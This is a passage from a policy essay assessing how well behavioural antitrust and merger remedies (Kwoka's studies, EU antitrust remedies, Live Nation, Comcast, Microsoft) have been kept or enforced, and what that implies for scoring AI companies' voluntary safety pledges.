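Michael Vita and David Osinski, two FTC economists, published a detailed critique, *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018). They had an interest in the outcome because Kwoka had accused their agency of leniency, but readers can check their main objections without trusting them.

Kwoka's conclusions about remedies rested on ten cases. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, pointed out that six had divestitures, four had conduct remedies, and three of the ten did not test the remedy. One of those three was the merger of the Evanston and Highland Park hospitals in Illinois. The FTC imposed a conduct remedy years after the merger, so a price rise before then can't show whether the remedy worked. The other two were acquisitions by Xidex, a microfilm company.

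Kwoka also gave no standard errors, which measure how far an average might be from the true value by chance. Vita argued that without them, nobody can tell whether 7% or 16% reflects a real effect or is mostly noise. In a later European review, the estimated price effects had a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points across all the mergers that went ahead, and 4.9 points across those with remedies. If Kwoka's four conduct cases varied as much as the full group, a rough 95% confidence interval around his 16% would run from about −3% to 35%, so he could not rule out that prices had stayed the same. If they varied only as much as the mergers with remedies, the interval would run from about 8% to 24%.

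The economists' third objection was that Kwoka gave every estimate the same weight, however imprecise. The standard method in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance (the variance is the square of the standard error). Suppose one study finds a price rise of 2% with a standard error of 1 point, and another finds 14% with a standard error of 6. The simple average is 8%, but with weights of 1 and 1/36 the average is about 2.3%, close to the more precise estimate.

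According to the critique, quoted in Abbott (2017), *FTC Economists' Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately "Weak" Merger Enforcement*, Kwoka also relied heavily on a few studies of a small and unrepresentative set of industries. Some of the mergers he included dated from the 1970s. Others, involving airlines and railways, had been decided by transport regulators rather than the FTC or the Department of Justice.

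### What survives of Kwoka's findings

In his reply, *A Response to the FTC Critique* (2017), Kwoka conceded that the three cases did not belong. According to Vita, Kwoka acknowledged that one of them, Xidex's purchase of Kalvar, had inflated his average for divestitures, which fell from 7.0% to 5.6% without it. Kwoka called the overstatement regrettable, but said 5.6% was still quite different from the zero he would expect if the remedies had been fully effective. He defended the older cases and those from other agencies as suitable evidence. He also argued that weighting by precision was not feasible for studies of this kind, and that some of his samples were too small for standard statistical tests.

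Vita answered that economists routinely use such weights, and that the textbook Kwoka said he preferred recommends them. He added that a sample too small to test is also too small to support sweeping conclusions. That second point is right, and it is the most damaging one in the exchange, because Kwoka had not presented his figures as tentative.

Kwoka has a better case on weighting than the textbook quotation suggests. Simple precision weights make most sense when every study estimates the same quantity, but mergers differ, and we may learn little about one from a very precise study of another. Some meta-analyses allow for this by adding the variance between cases to each study's variance. If true effects in the earlier example varied between mergers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the weighted average would be 5.6%, compared with 2.3% under simple precision weights. But this method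 also requires the standard errors that Kwoka did not report.

In *Reviving Merger Control* (2018), Kwoka complained more generally about critics who find a limitation in a study and then dismiss the study without showing that the limitation matters or considering the rest of the literature. The warning is fair, since other evidence, including the CMA's case studies, also suggests that behavioural remedies are hard to make work. But the limitation does matter here, because only seven of ten cases remain and nobody knows how precise their average is.

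The averages therefore cannot show that conduct remedies are worse than divestitures, let alone more than twice as bad. But they give no sign that American remedies reliably protected customers, which makes that claim hard to defend. Kwoka's argument about incentives does not depend on the averages. He has become more sceptical of divestitures, writing in *Revisiting Structural Remedies* that their record is considerably more mixed than many advocates would like to believe.

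### European mergers

Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell (2016) applied Kwoka's method to Europe in *What can merger retrospectives tell us?* They found 22 studies of 27 mergers. These gave 29 estimates, because two mergers had been studied by both difference-in-differences and simulation.

Their results look much better for remedies. Prices fell by 0.55% on average after the ten remedied mergers and rose by 5.14% after those that authorities approved without conditions. (Kwoka's slides give a 0.6% rise for the remedied mergers, perhaps from an earlier version of the review, but both figures are close to zero.) However, the gap depends heavily on one pharmaceutical merger, GSK/AstraZeneca, which appears twice, with estimated price rises of 34% and 42%. Without it, the average rise after unconditional approvals falls to 0.77%.

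The choice of method also affects the result. For remedied mergers, the six difference-in-differences estimates averaged −2.47%, and the four simulation estimates averaged +2.31%. None of the simulations included cost savings from the merger, and without those a simulation cannot predict a fall in prices. The average of −0.55% across all ten therefore includes four estimates that could not have been negative.

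Only one merger in the review had a behavioural remedy, so the review provides little evidence about such remedies. In that merger, Scottish & Newcastle's purchase of the brewer Courage, the remedy weakened ties between firms at different stages of the supply chain. The American and European averages do not contradict each other on behavioural remedies, because there is almost no European data on them. Mariuzzo and colleagues also warned against comparing the two samples, because the American mergers may have been in more concentrated markets, where price rises are more likely.

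The European studies also covered short periods. The review's year-by-year breakdown of difference-in-differences estimates included seven for remedied mergers in the first year, one in the second, one in the third and none after that. These estimates cannot show whether a remedy held for three years and then failed, as Müller's milk contract did.

### Hospitals under state supervision

American hospital mergers provide some evidence of what happens when conduct conditions end. Some states allow competing hospitals to merge under a certificate of public advantage, which shields the merger from antitrust law. In return, the merged hospital accepts conditions, often including limits on its prices or profits. These conditions resemble a behavioural remedy, except that state officials, rather than a competition authority, supervise them.

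Hospitals in Asheville, North Carolina, and Great Falls, Montana, merged under such certificates in the 1990s, and both states later ended their supervision. The FTC has pointed to substantial price increases at both hospital systems afterwards. This evidence is limited, since it covers only two systems and the FTC opposes these certificates. But the mechanism is straightforward, because the mergers outlasted the conditions and left the hospitals with the market power that had made the conditions necessary.

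Other conditions may do little even while they are in force. After the Evanston merger, the FTC required the hospitals to negotiate with insurers through separate teams. Osinski cites a 2015 study in which Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town simulated separate bargaining for another hospital merger and found that it would not have reduced the price increases. The teams would still have worked for the same owner, which benefits when a patient lost by one hospital goes to the other.

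### The European Commission's antitrust remedies

The most detailed comparison of conduct obligations comes from non-merger cases, in which the European Commission acts against abuse of a dominant position or agreements that restrict competition. Under Article 7 of the governing regulation, the Commission can find that a firm has broken the law and impose a remedy. Under Article 9, it can make commitments the firm has proposed binding without conclusively finding a breach. Article 9 commitments resemble merger remedies more closely than Article 7 remedies do, because the firm proposes them.

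In February 2025 the Commission published a retrospective it had commissioned, *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, by Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues. The law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA led the work. The team reviewed all 108 non-cartel decisions from 2003 to 2022. Of these, 63 contained remedies beyond an order to stop the offending conduct. The team examined twelve of them in depth, using interviews and questionnaires with Commission officials, the firms concerned and others in the market.

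The team rated each remedy's implementation and effectiveness separately. It judged effectiveness against the aim stated in the Commission's decision, so a remedy with a modest aim could score well more easily than an ambitious one.

Arenas (2025), in *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, lists the individual ratings. There are 13 because the 2004 Microsoft case contained two remedies. The team could not reach a conclusion on the Broadcom remedy, whose obligations were still running. The other twelve were rated as follows.

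| Implementation | Fully effective | Partly effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Partial | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Firms fully implemented nine of the twelve remedies, but only five were fully effective. MLex's *Study of EU antitrust remedies highlights shortcomings* (2025) reported that a third were not fully implemented, whereas *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, by several members of the team, reported that three-quarters were. The figures differ because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of rated remedies. Four of the twelve cases, counting Broadcom, lacked a rating of full implementation, while nine of the twelve rated remedies had one.

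Seven remedies fell short of their aims, and in four of those the firm had done everything required of it. This is the most useful result, and a single score would have hidden it. Stricter enforcement would not have helped in those four cases, because there was no breach to punish. The other three had compliance problems, but fixing them might not have been enough.

The clearest example is Microsoft, which had to offer a version of Windows without its media player so that other companies' players could compete. Microsoft did so but charged the same price as for the full version, so hardly anyone wanted it. The team rated the remedy fully implemented but not effective. Microsoft's later promise to show users a choice of browsers, which it broke, was a separate remedy.

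AI pledges also need both ratings, one for whether the developer kept its promise and one for whether the promise worked. If a reviewer records only whether a developer published its safety framework, the promise would count as a success even if the framework would never stop a dangerous release. A reviewer who looks only at whether harm occurred could blame the developer for breaking a promise it kept.

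The same distinction makes the FTC's results for vertical mergers less reassuring. Its 2017 study counted all four conduct remedies for such mergers as successes. According to Osinski, one of the main things FTC staff examined in these cases was whether the merged firms had effectively monitored and enforced measures such as firewalls, which stop confidential information from passing between parts of a company. That is largely a test of implementation, and a firewall can work as written but still leave competitors worse off if the merged firm can harm them in another way.

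### How much worse did behavioural remedies do?

Sciaudone and colleagues concluded that purely behavioural remedies were the least likely to be fully implemented and fully effective, but the ratings only weakly support this. Excluding Broadcom, the full implementation rate was 75% both for purely behavioural remedies (six of eight) and for those that were structural or had structural elements (three of four). The behavioural rate is lower only if Broadcom is included as a remedy that was not fully implemented.

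Purely behavioural remedies were fully effective slightly less often than the others, in three of eight cases compared with two of four. If one more behavioural remedy had been fully effective, the rates would have been equal. The stronger evidence against behavioural remedies is that both of the remedies rated not effective, one concerning Microsoft's media player and one limiting Mastercard's fees, were purely behavioural.

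Results also varied widely among remedies of the same type. The team classed three as price caps. Mastercard's was neither implemented nor effective. The one accepted by the chip designer Rambus was fully implemented but only partly effective, and the one accepted by the drug company Aspen was fully implemented and fully effective.

Firms fully implemented the remedies they had proposed themselves more often than those imposed on them, but the proposed remedies were less often fully effective. Of the six Article 9 remedies with a rating, which firms had proposed, five were fully implemented and two were fully effective. Of the six imposed under Article 7, four were fully implemented and three were fully effective. These differences are too small to prove anything, and the two outright failures were both under Article 7. But the pattern is what one would expect if firms offer things they can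 easily do, which is also a concern with AI pledges.

None of the seven remedies from decisions made between 2004 and 2012 was fully effective, whereas all five rated remedies from 2013 onwards were. The team sees this as a sign that the Commission has improved. That may well be right, but the later remedies also had less time to go wrong, and some were simple. One required the brewer AB InBev to put labels in several languages on its products. Anyone can check a label in a shop, and it is hard for the firm to comply in form only.

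### Which cases get which remedy

All these comparisons are open to selection bias because authorities do not assign remedies at random. A difference in results may come from differences between the mergers rather than between the remedies. Suppose conduct remedies went to mergers that would otherwise have raised prices by 25%, and divestitures went to mergers that would have raised them by 10%. If prices then rose by 16% and 7%, as in Kwoka's data, the conduct remedies would have prevented 9 percentage points of price increase and the divestitures only 3, even though prices rose more after the conduct remedies.

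Nobody knows the real figures, but there are reasons to think the cases differed. According to Kwoka's slides, authorities may turn to conduct remedies when a divestiture is impractical, for example when two airlines merge and the routes they share would be too expensive to run separately. Mariuzzo and colleagues describe work by Coate, who took 19 mergers the FTC had challenged and estimated how likely each challenge had been. Price increases were more common after the mergers with a high estimated probability, so the most worrying cases tended to turn out worse even though the FTC had intervened in all of them.

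Selection can also make conduct remedies look better, which may help explain why the FTC's study and Kwoka's book give such different impressions. Kwoka's data came from mergers and other arrangements between competitors, while the four conduct remedies that succeeded in the FTC's study all applied to vertical mergers, which usually threaten competition less. Both sets of results could be accurate for the cases they cover.

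According to ProMarket's summary of recent research on supermarket divestitures, merging companies in several case studies tended to sell their financially weaker stores, and to less capable buyers. In two of these cases, sales at the divested stores fell by 20% to 30% relative to comparable stores. Part of that decline may reflect problems the stores already had, but that is also a fault in the remedy, because the authority let the merging companies choose which stores to sell.

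Finally, researchers choose which cases to study. Those who study prices tend to pick industries with public data, such as airlines and petrol stations, and mergers that were difficult for the authority to decide. For the 2025 study, the team chose most of the Article 9 cases by measures of importance, such as the decision's length and number of downloads. It left out decisions still before the courts, including three against Google, and others that the courts had annulled. That was sensible, since the obligations might have changed, but it removed some of the cases that firms had fought hardest.

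To measure the effect of an AI pledge by the same method, researchers would need developers that had not signed it. Twenty companies have joined the Seoul commitments, including nearly all the leading American developers. That leaves mainly Chinese companies such as DeepSeek for comparison, and they differ from the signatories in the laws they face, the chips they can buy and how they release their models.

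## How individual behavioural remedies were kept, evaded or enforced

For some remedies, court filings and official decisions record details that averages leave out, such as how the firm evaded its promise, who noticed and what the authority did about it. The fullest record concerns Live Nation and Ticketmaster, whose promises about concert tickets have been before American courts on and off since 2010.

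### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

In 2009 Live Nation was the largest concert promoter in the United States, and Ticketmaster was the largest ticket seller for major venues. Promoters arrange artists' concerts and often choose the venues. Ticketmaster signed exclusive contracts with venues and earned a fee on every ticket. If the two companies merged, a venue that chose another ticket seller might lose Live Nation's concerts. Few venues could afford that, because a single concert can bring in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

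The Justice Department let the merger go ahead under a ten-year consent decree, which a federal court entered on 30 July 2010. The company promised not to retaliate against a venue for using or considering another ticket seller, and not to make its concerts conditional on the venue's use of Ticketmaster. As John Kwoka pointed out in an essay in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Remedies* (2020), the company could still bundle its services, seek a better deal from a competing venue and exercise its "business judgment". Moving a concert to a competing venue could therefore be legal or illegal, depending on the company's reason.

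In January 2020 the department told the court that the company had broken both promises repeatedly since 2012, most recently in March 2019. The Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) describes episodes at six unnamed venues. In 2017 a Live Nation promoter came to one venue's ticketing meeting, although the venue had not asked for concerts, and threatened to withhold concerts unless Ticketmaster got the contract. The venue chose a competitor with a better offer, and Live Nation booked no concerts there the following year. An executive at another venue reported that Ticketmaster's president had warned of a "nuclear" response and added that he would deny saying so. When a third venue picked a competitor, Live Nation stopped calling about bookings. A month later the venue returned to Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation resumed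 planning concerts there because it was "back in the family". The company denied the department's allegations.

Booking figures alone would rarely prove retaliation. Live Nation had expected to put on three or four concerts a year at the venue that then got none. If bookings varied randomly around that average, a year without any would occur 2% to 5% of the time (e⁻⁴ to e⁻³, by the Poisson formula for counts of independent events). That is suspicious, but a venue that averaged one concert a year would have an empty year 37% of the time. The department's case was much stronger because executives had stated their threats aloud and some venues had given investigators evidence of those threats.

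The company also disputed what the decree meant. According to Kwoka, it read the ban on withholding concerts as a ban on withholding all of them, which would have left it free to withhold some. The department considered the decree clear as written but reworded it anyway. Under the new text, withholding a single concert breaches the decree, and the government does not have to identify which concerts a venue lost. Lawyers on both sides had drafted the original wording and a judge had approved it, but it still allowed a decade of argument.

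The company paid no fine for the earlier conduct, only $3 million towards the government's costs. It did accept tighter terms, so Kwoka's conclusion that it had "simply gotten away with it" is a little harsh. The decree had been due to expire in July 2020 but now ran until the end of 2025, long enough for most venues' ticketing contracts to come up for renewal at least once. The department would choose an independent monitoring trustee, which the original decree had lacked. Each new violation would cost $1 million. The government would only have to show that a breach was more likely than not, and could bring a case up to four years after the decree ended. The company also had to send the decree to venues and encourage them to report violations.

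The first alleged threats date from early 2012. The government took the matter back to court nearly eight years later, when the original decree had less than seven months left.

Live Nation still faced accusations of retaliation after the monitor and the new penalty were introduced. At a trial in 2026, the former head of the Barclays Center, a Brooklyn arena, testified that Live Nation had threatened their wider concert relationship after the arena decided to leave Ticketmaster. Live Nation's concerts there fell from 23 in 2019 to 14 in 2022, according to NIVA's *Comments of the National Independent Venue Association* (2026). The concerts returned when the arena went back to Ticketmaster, according to a court filing by AEG (2026), which competes with Live Nation in promotion and ticketing. The fall on its own is weak evidence of retaliation, because the pandemic came between those two years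 and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

AEG and NIVA both want a court to break up the company, so they had reason to pick the most damaging testimony. But SeatGeek, a rival ticket seller, offered venues "retaliation insurance" in its contracts, which it would be unlikely to do if no venue took the threat of retaliation seriously.

### The government's third attempt

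In May 2024 the Justice Department and 30 state and district attorneys general brought a new monopolisation case against Live Nation rather than seeking to enforce the decree. They asked for structural relief, including the sale of Ticketmaster. According to the complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Sues to Break Up Live Nation, Ticketmaster ‘Monopoly’*, the decree "addressed a claim different from those at issue here" but had "failed to restrain" the company from breaking other antitrust laws.

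The trial began in March 2026. A week later the department settled, while 33 states and the District of Columbia carried on. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reported that the settlement would let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster and extend the ban on retaliation for eight years. It would cap Ticketmaster's main service fee at 15% in Live Nation's own amphitheatres and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. On 15 April the jury found for the states on every core federal claim. It put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the law triples to $5.16.

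By late November Judge Arun Subramanian had not decided whether to approve the settlement. If the verdict survives the company's challenges, he will hear the states' request for a break-up as early as February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028, 18 years after the original decree.

Some serious arguments support the settlement. A senior Justice Department official told reporters that it would bring consumers immediate relief and protect venues from retaliation, according to OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026). Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* (2026) argued that the judge had made a break-up unlikely by narrowing the case in February. The department also argued that the deal would help competition in markets where the judge had already ruled for the company,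 Complete Music Update (2026) reported. A settlement can cover those markets even though a trial could not.

Critics object mainly that the government has already tried this kind of remedy twice. The penalty would rise to $5 million per violation, but AEG compared that with Live Nation's annual revenue of more than $25 billion, which works out to $5 million in under two hours. AEG also objected that Live Nation could justify moving a concert by citing projected demand or a rival ticket seller's "capabilities", which are easy to claim afterwards and hard to disprove. NIVA noted that the $5 million penalty covers only arenas and amphitheatres with at least 8,000 seats. A judge could presumably still punish retaliation against a small club as contempt of court, but no amount has been set in advance.

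The conduct alleged between 2012 and 2019 was evasion. The 2020 settlement was also close to unenforceable, since officials described violations at six venues to a judge and then sought no fine for them. AEG identified a further problem that better enforcement would not solve. Venues know who controls the concerts, so they may stay with Ticketmaster without being threatened, and the remedy then fails even though the company has kept its promise.

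### Promises that depend on someone checking

The Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed the cable company Comcast to take control of NBCUniversal in 2011. Comcast would own channels that its competitors needed, and would carry channels that competed with its own. The remedy gave other firms rights of access, with arbitration if they could not agree terms. The government therefore did not have to set prices for television programmes, but an injured firm had to start a dispute with a company it relied on.

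The difficulty of enforcing the decree was apparent from the start. *Realigning Merger Remedies with the Goals of Antitrust* (Moss, 2018) quotes Richard Leon, the judge who reviewed the decree, as calling the government's ability to enforce it, and his own ability to oversee it, "to say the least, limited". Government lawyers, who were asking the court to approve the decree, had told him at a public hearing, "We can't enforce this decree."

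Some firms did use their rights under the FCC's conditions. Bloomberg, which runs a business news channel, won a dispute with Comcast over them in 2012. Stoller (2026), in *The Case Against Negotiating ‘Concessions’ in a Paramount-Warner Deal*, cites this as a sign of how hard enforcement was, because even a powerful company had struggled. The dispute also shows that an injured firm could complain and win, at least if it could afford to. A small channel with little money and no other large distributor would have found that much harder.

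Stoller's brief for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, describes two other Comcast promises that resemble AI pledges more closely. Comcast pledged to launch ten independent networks and signed deals with several, but some Black and Latino entrepreneurs complained that it never made their channels available to enough households for them to survive. If they were right, Comcast could keep the promise as written while defeating its purpose. Comcast also promised cheaper internet access for poor households. According to Stoller, executives later boasted that they had already planned the scheme and held it back to offer as a concession. If so, a reviewer would record full compliance even though the promise changed nothing.

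The access and arbitration terms expired while Comcast still owned NBCUniversal. These constraints ended without a breach, as did those on merged hospitals in North Carolina and Montana when the states stopped supervising them.

When Google bought ITA, also in 2011, it promised to keep supplying ITA's flight-search software on fair terms to the many online travel agencies that used it. It also promised a firewall to keep what it learned about those agencies away from its own travel products. However, employees could change jobs within Google and take their knowledge with them. Kwoka quotes the decree, which allowed employees to use whatever remained in their "unaided memory" provided they had not deliberately memorised it for that purpose, but nobody could check whether they had.

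Stoller reports that Google cut off small booking companies within five years and built products around its data advantages. He cites no finding that Google broke the decree, so the cause may be narrow or expired terms rather than evasion. The authorities have since improved their wording. When the office-supplies retailer Staples bought the wholesaler Essendant in 2019, anyone moving across the firewall first had to spend six months without access to the confidential data, and an outside monitor had to be told of the move. A monitor can verify both conditions. But Kwoka found little direct evidence on whether firewalls work, and a review of similar barriers inside financial firms described them as "extremely porous".

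A much simpler promise also failed. In 2018 the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven bought more than 1,000 fuel outlets from Sunoco, and the FTC's order restricted it from buying more in many of the same local markets. Compliance was easy to check because petrol station purchases are documented. The FTC nevertheless sued in 2023, alleging a breach, and in December 2025 the company settled for $4.5 million, which the FTC called a record penalty. That was about 6% of the maximum of $77 million that trade press had reported in 2023 it could face.

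Stoller uses the case to argue that some firms do not even keep track of their obligations. Similarly, a new employee at Coloplast had never heard of the price cap. AI developers face the same risk, because a team preparing a model for release may not know what the company signed at a summit two years earlier, particularly if nobody is responsible for checking.

### Authorities with something to take back

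Microsoft's promise to offer European Windows users a choice of browsers came from an antitrust case, not a merger. The European Commission made the commitment binding but relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. The choice screen later disappeared from many computers, and Microsoft's reports did not identify the breach for a long time. The promise was one of the easiest in these cases to check, since anyone setting up an affected computer could have looked for the screen, but users who had never seen it had no reason to notice it was gone. Once somebody noticed the breach, the Commission was able to enforce the promise, and it eventually fined Microsoft.

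Some authorities have used stronger sanctions than fines. The French competition authority withdrew its clearance of the merger between the pay-television companies Canal Plus and TPS after Canal Plus broke its commitments. Withdrawing clearance restores some of the bargaining power an authority loses when it approves a deal, but if the authority can no longer realistically separate the businesses, it has to decide on what terms they may stay together.

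New York's utility regulator went through a similar sequence with Charter, which had promised to extend its broadband network when it bought Time Warner Cable. After Charter fell short, the regulator revoked its approval of the merger. The two sides then negotiated new terms, and Charter stayed in the state. The threat of revocation gave Charter a reason to negotiate over a promise it had already failed to keep. The regulator could also count the homes added to the network, which helped it show the shortfall.

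When the telephone companies SBC and Ameritech merged, SBC agreed with the FCC to meet performance targets and make automatic payments if it missed them. Live Nation's penalty was fixed at $1 million per violation, but the government still had to prove that a concert had moved for the wrong reason. Under an automatic formula, the authority only has to measure performance and apply the agreed charge, without proving intent or persuading a judge that the breach deserves punishment. This works only for measurable promises, and a firm may decide that missing a target is worth the payment.

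### SoftBank's promises about Arm

The remedies discussed so far began with an authority that could stop a merger or punish a firm. By contrast, when the Japanese company SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016, it voluntarily made undertakings about Arm's headquarters and staff in Britain, and it kept them. These were not conditions of a competition clearance. British takeover rules did not require a bidder to make such promises, but they made the promises binding if the bidder made them formally.

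Under this mechanism, a company is free to decide whether to promise something but not to abandon the promise later. People often conflate these two decisions when they discuss voluntary pledges. The bidder has a reason to volunteer, because a firm promise may win over politicians, employees and shareholders who would ignore a vague one, and the rules make the promise more valuable to them. A bidder that wants to keep its options open can stay silent, but it cannot gain goodwill from a formal undertaking and then treat it as an aspiration.

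AT&T told a judge in 2018 that its purchase of Time Warner would enable the companies to reduce consumer prices. Stoller reports that prices went up within weeks of the merger. This did not break a promise, because AT&T had made a prediction in court, not an undertaking to customers.

Most AI pledges are closer to AT&T's statement than to SoftBank's undertakings. A developer that announces it will test its models before release gets credit immediately, and usually no rule sets what it must do afterwards. A law could keep such pledges voluntary but bind developers that register one. SoftBank's case supports this idea only weakly, because outsiders could check its promises, it could keep them without giving up the business it had bought, and it may have intended to do most of what it promised. A binding pledge to withhold a finished AI model would be a harder test. Some developers would also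 respond to such a law by pledging less.

The cases compare as follows. The last column names the type of failure where the record supports one.

| Case | Promise | What happened | Consequence | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Nation, 2010 decree | No retaliation against venues | Alleged breaches at six venues, 2012–2019 | Extension, monitor and $3 million in costs, but no fine | Evasion, partly unenforceability |
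| Live Nation, 2020 decree | The same, with clearer wording | Testimony of continued pressure | New lawsuit in 2024; states won in 2026; remedy undecided | Evasion, as alleged |
| Comcast/NBCUniversal | Access for rivals, with arbitration | Some disputes; terms later expired | Injured firms had to bring cases | Erosion |
| Google/ITA | Fair supply and a firewall | Complaints about lost access | No penalty on record here | None proved |
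| 7-Eleven/Sunoco | Limits on further purchases | FTC alleged a breach | $4.5 million settlement | Evasion, as alleged |
| Microsoft | Choice of browsers | Self-reporting missed a long breach | Fine | Evasion |
| Canal Plus/TPS | Commitments on pay television | Breaches | Clearance withdrawn | Evasion |
| Charter/Time Warner Cable | A larger broadband network | Charter fell short | Approval revoked, then new terms | Evasion |
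| SBC/Ameritech | Performance targets | Payments tied to missed targets | Automatic charge | Built to avoid unenforceability |
| SoftBank/Arm | Headquarters and staff in Britain | SoftBank complied | None needed | None |

### What the record leaves out

Nobody could calculate a compliance rate from these cases, which are well known because somebody sued, an authority imposed a fine or revoked its approval, or the deal was famous. When a firm keeps an obscure promise for seven years, nobody has reason to go to court. Centrica's good record at the Rough gas store came to light mainly because British officials went back to ask about it. The strong sanctions are also unrepresentative, since withdrawing approval of a merger attracts attention partly because it is so rare.

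Unrecorded compliance makes behavioural remedies look worse than they are, but Stoller argues that unrecorded breaches, which make them look better, are a severe problem. American agencies have hundreds of decrees and, in his view, too few staff to check them. Injured firms are afraid to complain because the merged company now has more power over them. Courts are reluctant to punish violations, and merging firms know all this when they sign.

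In at least one case, Live Nation's, there is good evidence that venues feared retaliation. The Justice Department withheld the six venues' names from its 2020 motion to protect them, and wrote that venues throughout the industry had come to expect retaliation. Moss argues more generally that conduct remedies depend on small firms coming forward, and that the clauses meant to protect those firms are weak. The FTC's study found that even buyers of divested businesses hesitate to complain. But Live Nation is an extreme case. By the government's count, it supplies about 60% of the concerts at major venues, and few merged firms have that much control over the people who might report them.

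Fear may not be the only reason witnesses stay silent. According to AEG's filing, Ticketmaster shared its fees with venues that signed exclusive contracts. Those venues risked losing something if they complained, but they also profited from the arrangement, while fans and artists bore much of the cost. Anti-retaliation clauses don't remove the incentive to stay silent when the best-placed witness also benefits. An employee with shares in an AI company may have a similar incentive.

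The claim about staffing is plausible, though Stoller gives no figures for how many people check decrees or how many are needed. Isabelle de Silva, then head of the French authority, said in a 2020 interview in CPI Antitrust Chronicle that monitoring behavioural remedies is often a heavy burden for both officials and companies. But Ofgem needed less than one full-time employee to supervise Centrica, because it knew the industry and received regular data. An agency with hundreds of decrees in unrelated industries has neither advantage, and assigning one employee to each decree would require a large new department.

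Stoller also cites lawyers' observation that civil contempt actions over antitrust decrees are rare. That fits his argument, but they would also be rare if most firms complied. The absence of a known breach is stronger evidence of compliance when breaches are more likely to become public. Suppose firms break 50 of 100 remedies and three in ten breaches become public. Then 85 remedies have no known breach, but firms broke 35 of them, or 41%. If nine in ten breaches became public, firms would have broken only 5 of the 55 remedies with no known breach, or 9%.

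Nobody knows the true numbers, and the chance of detection must vary widely between promises. It should be high for a price cap in public tenders and low for a rule about what employees remember. The cases suggest that breaches can stay hidden for years even when many people witness them, as with Live Nation's threats, which executives at several venues knew about, and the breach involving Windows, which millions of people used.

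So Stoller is probably right that known cases understate the number of breaches, at least where the injured firms depend on the company that made the promise. But this evidence isn't enough to support his conclusion that authorities should refuse all such promises. That would require knowing how often firms comply when nobody is looking, which is also unknown because breaches go unreported. The uncertainty is greater for AI pledges about security or internal testing, because an outsider harmed by a breach might never learn that the company had made a relevant promise, let alone broken it.

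## How AI companies score against their pledges

A competition authority can demand records from a firm that has accepted a remedy, but researchers checking whether AI companies keep their pledges mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. Several teams have still scored companies on the pledges or on the safety frameworks that followed from them. The scores reflect what companies disclose reasonably well, but they are a much less reliable guide to what companies do.

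### Eight commitments, thirty indicators

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the White House commitments of 2023. It scored the fifteen companies that signed that year and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the pledge. On each indicator, a company got a 1 if they found that it had published material showing it had done what the passage required, and a 0 otherwise. They counted only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored journalism and leaks.

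Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Since about half the final scores were 1s, two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The team blamed the disagreements mainly on the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

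OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple met four, or 13%. The average varies between versions of the paper. The published conference version, used here, gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the preprint's abstract gives 53% and an abstract for the NeurIPS conference gives 52%. These small differences matter less than how the points add up.

Watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%. But half the companies, eight in all, made no models that produce sound or images. All eight received full marks, many of them for a commitment that did not apply to their products. Without the 32 points they earned this way, the overall average falls to 50%.

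The scoring was too harsh in at least one place. Companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include those systems in their existing reward programmes. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got 50%, although the pledge says "or". The average score for this commitment was 34%. On the more natural reading, half the companies complied, because eight did at least one of the two.

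### How one sentence becomes a score

The commitment to protect model weights shows the method's main weakness. Part of it reads "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". According to the full version of the study, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights specifically to earn this point, so limits on access to data or code did not count.

The researchers searched each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies for a passage that met this test, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had such a passage and received a 1. Anthropic received a 0, but earned points for its other security practices and for a programme to detect insider threats. Each point was worth a third of a company's score for weight security and a thirtieth of its total.

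Suppose one developer keeps its weights on isolated machines that only eleven engineers can reach. It logs every access but publishes none of this, because a description might help a thief. Suppose a second developer states on its website that only authorised staff who need the weights for their work can reach them, but it has authorised 2,000 people and never reviews the list. The first developer would score 0 and the second would score 1, and the scorers would have no way to tell that they had ranked them the wrong way round.

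Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may comply without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their own conduct. But Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security, since at least one company had met each of the security indicators.

Companies averaged 17% on weight security, and eleven scored zero. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the full version's table awards Palantir all three points while the text lists it among the companies with none. Removing those points lowers the average to 17%. Three of the 480 scoring decisions, all about one company, therefore changed this commitment's average by six percentage points.

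A simple formula shows how little 17% reveals about actual security. Let *c* be the share of companies that comply, *d* the chance that a complying company publishes enough to earn the point, and *f* the chance that a company earns it without complying. The expected score is then

*cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

If *f* is 5% and complying companies publish enough 80% of the time, a score of 17% implies that only 16% of companies comply. If complying companies instead publish enough 20% of the time, the same score implies that 80% comply. The second case is plausible because companies have good reasons to say little about security.

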